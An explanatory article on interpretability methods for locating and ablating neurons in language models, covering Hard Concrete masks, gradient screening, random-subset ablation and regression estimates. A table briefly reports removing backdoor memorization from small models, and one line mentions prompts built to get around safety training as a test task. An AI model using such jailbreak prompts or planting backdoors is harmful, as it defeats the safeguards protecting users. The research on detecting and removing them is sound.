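Hard Concrete replaces each fixed mask value with a random one that is usually exactly 0 or 1. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, introduced the method for pruning. Each neuron has a trainable number α that controls how likely it is to stay on. At every training step, the procedure is:

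1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for each neuron.
2. Compute s = σ((log(u/(1 − u)) + log α)/β), where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The temperature β is a setting, and a lower temperature pushes s towards 0 or 1.
3. Stretch the result to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, using 1.2s − 0.1.
4. Clip it, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. This is the mask value m.
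5. Run the model with these mask values, and change every α to reduce the memorization loss plus λ times the expected number of neurons left on.

Without the stretch, s could approach 0 or 1 but never reach either. A plain on–off switch would reach both but provide no gradient for training. Because the randomness comes from u, the mask value changes smoothly with α for a given u, wherever it has not been clipped.

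The expected count in step 5 is the sum of each neuron's chance of having a mask value above zero. As Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) explain in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, this follows from the distribution's formula, so training can minimize it directly:

expected count = sum over neurons of σ(log α + 2.4β)

The 2.4 comes from the limits of the stretch. With β at 0.5, the chances for a single neuron are:

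| log α | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 | Attribution score, σ(log α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 86% | 13% | 1% | 0.05 |
| 0 | 23% | 54% | 23% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 86% | 0.95 |

Once training has pushed α far in either direction, most runs use neurons that are fully on or off, as they will be when the researcher removes some of them. Hard Concrete's penalty also doesn't reward turning a neuron partly down, because a neuron at 0.2 still counts as on. In Slimming, turning a neuron down from 1 to 0.2 cuts its L1 penalty by 80%.

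### Why a mask can reveal redundant neurons

Neurons A and B each send a signal of 1, and a later layer caps their sum at 1, so removing either one alone changes nothing and both get a zero-out score of zero. Slimming starts with both at full strength and lowers them together. The loss doesn't change until each reaches 0.5, where their sum equals the cap. Lowering them further would hurt the prediction, so with a moderate penalty both stop at 0.5, while a useless neuron continues down to zero. The mask therefore separates the redundant pair from the useless neuron, whereas single removals give all three a score of zero.

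Training with Hard Concrete, by contrast, tends to keep one neuron of the pair at random and discard the other. If each neuron has a 50% chance of being on, both are off a quarter of the time, and the prediction then fails. Keeping one always on and the other always off gives the same expected number of active neurons, but the prediction never fails.

The same reasoning applies to neurons in different layers, because a single mask covers all layers and every training step runs the whole model. The result also depends on how later layers compensate and on the curvature of the loss.

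### The cost in training steps

Each training step updates every mask value and takes about as much computation as three forward passes. Ghosal and colleagues, who used Chang and colleagues' code, trained Hard Concrete masks for 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 steps on a model with 344 million parameters and 98,304 neurons. That is equivalent to about 3,000 to 12,000 forward passes, so an exhaustive sweep would take 8 to 33 times as much computation.

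The advantage of pruning over the sweep grows with model size if the number of steps stays about the same, because only the sweep needs more runs for a larger model. On Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete took a minute.

Tuning can use up much of this saving. Ghosal and colleagues tried three penalty weights (100, 500 and 1,000) and the three step counts on five texts. If they tested every combination, tuning took about as much computation as three exhaustive sweeps of the same model. But a researcher only has to tune once and can reuse the settings for hundreds of texts.

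### Masks against gradient scores

Learning a mask jointly does not guarantee the best result. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared masks with gradient scores and exact patching on four kinds of task, including completing the "Mary and John" sentences and answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. Each method had to find a circuit, a part of the model that can do the task alone. Most methods scored the connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks rather than single neurons.

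For each method, the researchers built circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, and gave everything outside the circuit its value on a matched prompt. They then measured how much of the intact model's preference for the right answer survived:

faithfulness = (margin of the circuit − margin with everything replaced) / (margin of the intact model − margin with everything replaced)

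A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the model. The benchmark's main score is the average distance from 1 over all circuit sizes, so lower is better. The last column below instead gives the probability that a correct connection outranks an incorrect one in a model that the researchers trained to use a known circuit.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, colours | Known circuit |
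|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, from the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, from the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The mask does about as well as integrated gradients on the names task but clearly worse on the colours task. Exact patching, the closest equivalent of a zero-out sweep, is the best method on GPT-2 small but poor everywhere else. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because the effects of patching components one at a time may not predict the effect of patching them together. It also scores worse than random choice on the known circuit, which non-additive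 effects alone would not obviously explain.

Li and Janson's learned mask also needed too much memory for the two larger models. Memory is mostly a problem for masks over connections, because a model has far more connections than components. A neuron mask needs only one trainable number per neuron, and Chang and colleagues trained theirs on Pythia-6.9B with a single 48-gigabyte GPU. Gradient scores could be computed for all the models. On Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues found that relevance patching scored best on three of the benchmark's tasks and second best on the other two.

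Gradient scores can also give a mask a better starting point. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition on the same benchmark, in which one team used integrated-gradient scores as the starting values for Edge Pruning. That method, from *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024), learns a mask over connections. The competition's second measure is the average faithfulness itself, which can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out parts that favour the wrong answer. On GPT-2 small, the combination scored 2.37, compared with 1.85 for the gradient scores alone. On Qwen, it improved the score only slightly for names, from 1.63 to 1.71, and not at all for colours. Averaging the mask's scores with three sets of gradient scores did slightly better still, with 2.43 on GPT-2 small and,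 on Qwen, 1.88 for names and 1.19 for colours.

### Small circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Masks did much better than gradient scores in a study at OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

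The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask over single neurons, attention channels, and the points where blocks read from and write to the residual stream. Each mask value is exactly 0 or 1 at every training step. A step function has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the gradient of a sigmoid instead. Training minimizes the task loss plus a penalty on the number of units kept, and discarded units are set to their average activations instead of zero. They then look for the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15.

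At every loss Gao and colleagues tried, these masks gave much smaller circuits than ranking units by gradient attribution. Circuits in the sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with a similar loss on general text. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. Gao and colleagues also tried a Hard Concrete version of their pruning but could not get it to outperform the step-function version, so Hard Concrete is not necessarily the best way to train a nearly binary mask.

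The contrast with *MIB* may come partly from the units, since Gao and colleagues masked single neurons and channels. They also put far more effort into tuning. For each model-task pair, they ran 256 pruning jobs with different settings, in 32 rounds of eight. Results were generally poor at first and improved dramatically by the end.

Even then, the masks kept some units that hardly affected the loss, and the researchers removed these by hand. They also had to rescale the pruned model's outputs because its confidence was often poorly calibrated. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's "true computations". A mask is trained only to preserve the output, so it can do this through computations that the intact model doesn't normally use.

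Gao and colleagues checked that the intact model depends on the circuits. Removing a circuit alone severely damaged performance on the task. This is stronger evidence than the mask's own loss, which shows only that the circuit is sufficient.

### Sensitivity to the settings

Hard Concrete has more settings than Slimming: Chang and colleagues also had to choose its temperature and the starting value of α. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) shows how far results can vary. It reports tests on number sequences that closely resemble those of Sakarvadia and colleagues. Before any removal, the models in the two studies completed almost the same share of the noisy sequences, at about 35%, and had the same accuracy of 97.0%. The table gives the percentage still memorized, followed by accuracy:

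| Method and material | Sakarvadia and colleagues | *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete, noise | 9.1 / 94.7% | 0 / 75.0% |
| Hard Concrete, backdoor | 0.2 / 96.9% | 0 / 75.0% |
| Slimming, noise | 3.0 / 90.3% | 0 / 63.3% |
| Slimming, backdoor | 25.3 / 96.0% | 0 / 57.1% |
| Zero-out ablation, noise | 29.3 / 92.9% | 22.2 / 96.9% |
| Zero-out ablation, backdoor | 99.5 / 97.0% | 99.4 / 73.4% |

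In the newer tests, both mask methods removed everything, but they severely damaged the model. Hard Concrete looks very different depending on which study one reads. Zero-out ablation's accuracy on the backdoor models also differs by more than 23 points between the studies, so the settings for training the masks can't be the only cause. The share of neurons removed may also contribute.

Ghosal and colleagues chose the settings that gave the lowest loss on ordinary text after removal. This criterion favours masks that do little damage, and may have made Hard Concrete look weaker at forgetting in their results.

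### One sufficient set among several

If a mask keeps neuron A and discards neuron B, the neurons it keeps are sufficient for the behaviour. But removing A from the full model leaves B in place, and the model predicts the text as well as before. The six "an" neurons show the same problem in a real model. Two of them are enough to preserve most of the behaviour, but removing any two does limited damage. A strict mask could therefore keep only two neurons whose removal would leave much of the behaviour intact.

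DEL tests removal, so the masks' objective does not guarantee their good results there. A mild penalty helps by keeping some of the backup neurons. Because Hard Concrete depends on random draws, a researcher can train several masks with different draws and see which neurons recur. On Pythia-6.9B, training ten masks for one text would take about ten minutes.

The more direct remedy is to train for forgetting. *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained Hard Concrete masks to make two GPT-Neo models worse at predicting personal details such as names and email addresses. It alternated this with ordinary training on the text to preserve the models' general ability, and penalized the number of neurons switched off. Switching off only A doesn't improve this objective, so the mask has to switch off B as well. Sakarvadia and colleagues' BalancedSubnet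 applies the same idea to single weights.

The penalty controls how many neurons Chen and colleagues' method finds. As they weakened it, the share of neurons found rose from almost zero to 3.5%, at which point the model had forgotten nearly all the personal details in a set of court judgments. But accuracy on other text began to fall once the share passed 2%, so they chose a compromise. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it lowered accuracy on the personal details from 63.3% to 20.0%, and on other text from 80.0% to 74.7%.

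A Hard Concrete score of 0.95 means that training strongly favoured keeping the neuron, given the penalty and the other neurons kept. Unlike a zero-out score, no mask value measures how much removing a neuron raises the loss. Hard Concrete scores also aren't comparable between masks trained with different penalties.

### Neurons that also serve other texts

Chang and colleagues use only the target text when they apply Slimming and Hard Concrete, so these methods also keep neurons required for English in general. Different targets still share some neurons even when training includes other text. Chen and colleagues found that the neurons for different examples of the same category, such as two sets of dates, overlapped heavily, while those for different categories overlapped less.

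In Ghosal and colleagues' experiments with children's stories, removal after Hard Concrete localization only partly succeeded. Unlike integrated gradients, Hard Concrete worked poorly even on the random token strings.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that the cause lies in how models learn. In a simplified two-layer linear network, they compare two ways to memorize a text: adjusting features the network already uses for other text, or using a direction that the network uses for no other text. They prove that training in this setting, which favours solutions with small weights, does not reach the second solution. The proof rests on strong assumptions, but it gives a reason why even a perfect mask might be unable to separate a memorized text from general ability.

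Their alternative, Memorization Sinks, creates the separation during training. They set aside 30% of each layer's neurons as "sinks" and give every text an identifier that switches on a fixed subset of them. The other 70% are on for all texts. Because the same sinks are on whenever a text recurs, what is peculiar to that text can accumulate there with less interference from other texts. After training, the researchers switch off all the sinks.

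On the children's stories, this removed more of the memorization for a given drop in general ability than either Hard Concrete or integrated gradients. Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on one and two billion tokens. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories, and the models predicted new stories about as well as normally trained models. The method still worked when 10% of the repeats had wrong identifiers, but it worked much less well at 50%. It also has to be part of training from the start, so it can't help a developer whose model has already memorized a text.

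## When is an exhaustive sweep worth running, and what can replace it?

An exhaustive sweep is worth running when there are few neurons to test, or when a researcher needs exact scores to check a faster method. To find a few strong neurons in a large model, a researcher can rank every neuron by gradient and ablate only those at the top, which takes far less computation. This leaves strong neurons with low gradient scores untested. Ablating neurons in groups can catch some of them, but it works well only if the effects of separate neurons roughly add up.

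### When exact scores are affordable

A sweep took less than a minute on Sakarvadia and colleagues' very small models. In a larger model, a researcher can sweep a single layer, which in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, or 3% of the total. This makes sense only if the researcher has a reason to expect the behaviour in that layer, but memorized texts tend to be spread over many layers.

Another option is to measure only a short list of candidate neurons. Yavuz measured every neuron in two layers for the questions about capital cities, but for the harder questions measured only the 300 neurons with the highest gradient estimates.

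Even a one-layer sweep needs efficient code. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed 4,065 sparse-autoencoder features, one at a time, from one layer of a cell-biology model. Computing the intact model's results once and storing them cut the running time from about 20 days to 17.7 hours on one Apple M2 Max chip.

Exact scores are also the only way to find out which strong neurons a faster score misses. A random sample of neurons is a poor substitute, because a sample of 5,000 in Llama-3.1-8B would contain, on average, only about one of the 100 strongest.

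### Screening and verification

For a large model, the usual procedure is:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass, and give every neuron a gradient score.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the score, ignoring its sign.
3. Ablate the top neurons one at a time and measure the true change in loss.
4. Rank those neurons again by the measured change.

In step 3, verifying 1,000 neurons on Llama-3.1-8B takes 1,000 forward passes, about 0.2% of the 458,752 in a full sweep. Screening adds the equivalent of three more. At the speed Chang and colleagues measured on Pythia-6.9B, both would take about a minute in total, compared with seven and a half hours for the full sweep. Verifying 10,000 neurons would take ten minutes.

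As Nanda warned, verification exposes false positives but not false negatives, because nobody ablates the neurons at the bottom of the list. If saturation or cancellation has pushed a neuron with a large effect down to 200,000th place, researchers will miss it unless they verify that far down.

Kramár and colleagues compare screening methods by counting the forward passes a researcher needs, including the screening itself, to verify the K neurons with the largest true effects. With a perfect ranking, the researcher would need K passes. Suppose a gradient score ranks nine of the ten strongest neurons in its top 50 and the tenth at number 5,000. Verifying the first nine takes about 50 passes, and reaching the tenth raises the total to about 5,000.

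Agreement between two gradient methods is somewhat reassuring. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, relevance patching and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons in Pythia-1B, and all 18 neurons of the final circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings. But the candidates for that circuit came from relevance patching, so the circuit could not include any neuron that relevance patching had missed.

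### Removing many neurons in each run

Kramár and colleagues tested three ways to reduce the number of runs by changing many neurons at once. They used activation patching, but the procedures work the same way with zero-out ablation.

**Fixed blocks.** The researcher shuffles the neurons into blocks of equal size, ablates each block in one run, and then tests individual neurons, starting with those in the block that had the largest effect. With blocks of 250, Llama-3.1-8B needs 1,836 runs for the blocks and 2,500 to test every neuron in the top ten blocks, or 4,336 in all. With blocks of 60, the same search takes 8,246 runs because there are many more blocks to test first. This method relies on the assumption that a block containing a strong neuron has a large effect as a whole.

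**Hierarchical blocks.** At each step, the researcher splits the block with the largest effect into three and ablates each part separately. If only one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B had any effect, this search would find it in 12 rounds of three runs each. It relies on a stronger assumption, that the neuron's effect remains visible when thousands of others are ablated with it.

**Random subsets.** In each run, every neuron has the same small probability p of being ablated, independently of the others. The estimate for a neuron is then:

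estimated effect = (average effect of the runs that ablate it) − (average effect of the runs that leave it on)

Kramár and colleagues set p to 0.01 or 0.03, after finding that larger values consistently did worse. At p = 0.01, 10,000 runs on Llama-3.1-8B would ablate each neuron about 100 times.

Every run gives some information about every neuron, but the estimates are noisy because thousands of other neurons are off at the same time. If effects add up exactly, the standard error of each estimate is √(S/M), where S is the sum of every neuron's squared effect and M is the number of runs. With 10,000 runs, an effect is at least three standard errors from zero only if its square is at least 0.09% of S. So if a memory were spread evenly over more than about 1,100 neurons, none of their effects would reach that threshold.

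### Regression on random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, use similar runs but fit a regression to the results. Their method, COAR, works as follows:

1. Zero a random few per cent of the model's components and record the output, such as the margin of the right answer.
2. Repeat this many thousands of times.
3. Find the constant b and the scores w that best fit all the recorded outputs in the formula below.

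predicted output = b + (sum of the scores w of the components left on)

The regression accounts for which other components were off in each run, whereas the random-subset estimate treats their effects as noise. The regression assumes that each component adds a fixed amount to the output, regardless of which others are off.

COAR can require more computation than a sweep. For GPT-2, Shah and colleagues used 200,000 runs to score 64,512 components, each a single weight vector from the attention or feed-forward blocks. Removing each component once would have taken about a third as many runs. The extra runs better predict the effect of removing several components together. When they removed new random sets of 2.5% of the components, the predicted and actual outputs had an average correlation of 0.85.

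COAR was compared with single removals only on image classifiers. When 5% of the 22,720 filters in one network were removed, the correlation was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for the sum of single-removal effects. These tests used random sets, which rarely contain many of the most important components. But COAR's scores also worked for choosing which filters to delete. Removing eight filters picked by COAR cut the network's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy intact.

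### How the methods compared

In Kramár and colleagues' comparison, the group methods found the strongest components with fewer passes than testing them one at a time in random order. Gradient screening needed fewer still, even though the researchers gave the group methods an advantage by picking the best block sizes and sampling settings for each case. Gradient screening had no settings to tune.

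The curves also show how much false negatives increase the compute a search needs. When the researchers asked each method to find only 90% of the strongest components instead of all of them, the results showed that gradient screening had badly misranked only a small minority. GradDrop can help with those, but it adds a fixed amount of compute, which is wasted if the plain ranking has missed nothing.

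For neurons, Kramár and colleagues recommend attribution patching, adding GradDrop only when studying a single prompt. They suggest group methods mainly for larger components, such as whole layers, where gradients may be less accurate. Blocks of components are easiest to interpret on a single prompt. Random subsets of components suit many prompts, because each run can use a different prompt, while a block search has to start again for every prompt.

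### A bound on what screening missed

Kramár and colleagues also use random subsets to estimate how strong an undetected neuron could be:

1. Set aside the top-ranked components, 1,024 in their tests.
2. Ablate random subsets of the rest.
3. For each remaining neuron, calculate d, the estimated effect from the formula above, and its standard error.
4. Choose a threshold θ and test whether the data rule out a true effect of θ or more.
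5. Find the lowest θ that the data rule out for every neuron.

The test in step 4 is Welch's t-test, a standard way to compare two averages:

t = (θ − |d|) / (standard error of d)

Suppose the neuron that is hardest to rule out has a d of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01. For 99% confidence, t is about 2.33, so θ is 0.02 + 2.33 × 0.01, or about 0.043. The researcher can be 99% confident that no neuron outside the list changes the loss by more than 0.043. More runs shrink the standard error and lower the bound.

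In one of Kramár and colleagues' examples, the bound on missed effects fell to the size of the largest one fairly early. In another, which averaged over many prompts, no large effect was missed and the bound kept falling. The check in this second example took much less computation than verifying 1,024 components on every prompt.

### Where adding up fails

Ablating neurons in fixed or hierarchical blocks can miss important ones even when their effects add up. If removing one neuron in a block raises the loss by 0.5 and removing another lowers it by 0.5, removing the whole block leaves the loss unchanged, and the researcher may never test the neurons inside it.

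Redundancy is a problem for random subsets too. With p at 0.01, a given pair of neurons is off together in about one run in 10,000, and all six of the "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are off together in one run in a trillion. The runs therefore almost never remove enough of a redundant group to reveal it.

Interactions between neurons also bias the estimates. Kramár and colleagues show that when neurons interact only in pairs, the random-subset estimate equals:

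true single effect + p × (sum of the neuron's interactions with all the others)

Neurons A and B from the earlier example have no effect alone and an interaction of 3, so each gets an estimate of 0.03 when p is 0.01. This is more than the zero they get in a sweep, but it is hard to distinguish from noise. Small interactions can also add up to a large bias. At the same p, a neuron that interacts with 10,000 others by 0.001 each has 0.1 added to its estimate.

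The bound on missed neurons has the same limits. It also covers only the effects of ablating one neuron at a time, so even a correct bound would not rule out a pair like A and B.

Removing more components can even undo the effect of removing fewer. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) looked for the smallest number of top-ranked components whose removal changes a model's prediction. A binary search is fast, but it assumes that once removing the top k changes the prediction, removing more will keep it changed. This assumption was false for 11% to 28% of predictions. The paper attributes the reversals to later parts of the model compensating for the larger removal.

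### Rule extraction with a gradient screen

Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, combine a gradient screen with hierarchical ablation. They want to find units that control a behaviour and attach a readable rule to each. One of their tasks is arithmetic with numbers up to 299. The procedure is:

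1. Find rules that separate the problems a model solves from those it gets wrong, using properties such as "result between 175 and 200".
2. Score the model's units with a version of integrated gradients and keep the high scorers as candidates.
3. In each layer, replace a group of candidates with their average activations and count how many answers change between right and wrong. If the true share is unlikely to reach 20%, drop the group. Otherwise, split it in two and repeat.
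4. For each single unit that remains, find a rule that predicts which answers change when it is removed.

The units are entries of a feed-forward block's output, not single neurons. To check step 3, Sovrano and colleagues also removed every candidate one at a time. The table shows how many of the units whose removal changed at least 20% of answers were found by the group search, and how much computation that search used as a share of the full sweep's.

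| Model | Units that break right answers | Cost | Units that correct wrong answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 120 of 160 | 1.96% | 11 of 168 | 1.46% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 38 of 38 | 2.63% | 3 of 23 | 0.42% |
| GPT-J-6B | 298 of 398 | 4.06% | 10 of 16 | 0.41% |

The search found all 89 units whose removal broke at least half of the right answers, but missed most units whose removal corrected mistakes. A likely reason is that removing a large group damages the model's arithmetic, so few wrong answers become right and the search drops the group. Across this task and a second one, which used prompts designed to get around safety training, the search took 2.14% of the computation of a full sweep. It found 66% of all the units and 97% of the strongest.

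Those figures exclude any units the gradient screen had already discarded, because the full sweep tested only the units that passed the screen. In Qwen2-1.5B, the screen probably discarded nothing, since it kept 43,008 units, which is the whole model (28 layers of 1,536 entries). When Sovrano and colleagues made the screen stricter, the number of located units with a rule fell from 37 to 24.

On Qwen2-7B, verifying only the 50 units with the highest gradient scores on arithmetic would have missed most of the strongest units. None of those 50 were in layers 3 and 4, but 42 of the 50 units with the largest measured effects were. The gradient score compares pairs of prompts while the ablation counts changed answers, so not all of the mismatch is error in the gradient. Even so, it is a good reason to verify far more than 50 units.

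Locating a unit was also easier than explaining it. Across both tasks and all three models, the search located 1,749 units, but only 399 of them had a rule that predicted changed answers well on held-out problems.

### Choosing a method by purpose

Whatever method selects the neurons, the first check is to remove the same number of random neurons from each layer and compare the effects. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) did this for 5,228 neurons linked to grammar, about 1.1% of a model's total. Removing them changed the grammatical category of the predicted word 41.2% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for random neurons.

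A second check is to test the neurons on prompts that weren't used to choose them. Shilov and colleagues found their groups on one set of ten million prompts and tested them on another ten million. A third check is split-half agreement, which compares rankings from two halves of the data. Single-neuron scores failed this check in Mishra's experiment.

The table gives a reasonable starting point for a model with several billion parameters. It counts a backward pass as two forward passes.

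| Purpose | Method | Passes needed | Main risk | Check to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank single neurons | Gradient screening and verification, or a full sweep of one layer | 1,000 to 15,000 | Strong neurons with low gradient scores | Random-subset bound, split-half agreement |
| Delete a behaviour | Mask trained to forget | Thousands | Backup neurons, damage to other texts | Remove the whole set, compare with random neurons of equal number, test other texts |
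| Explain a prediction | Screening and verification, then every subset of a short list | About 1,000, plus 4,096 for a list of 12 | Redundant neurons that each score low | Held-out prompts, keeping only the chosen neurons on |
| Prune a model | Gradient scores averaged over varied text | 3 per text | Neurons that are harmless alone but not together | Loss on held-out text after removing the whole set, compared with random neurons of equal number |
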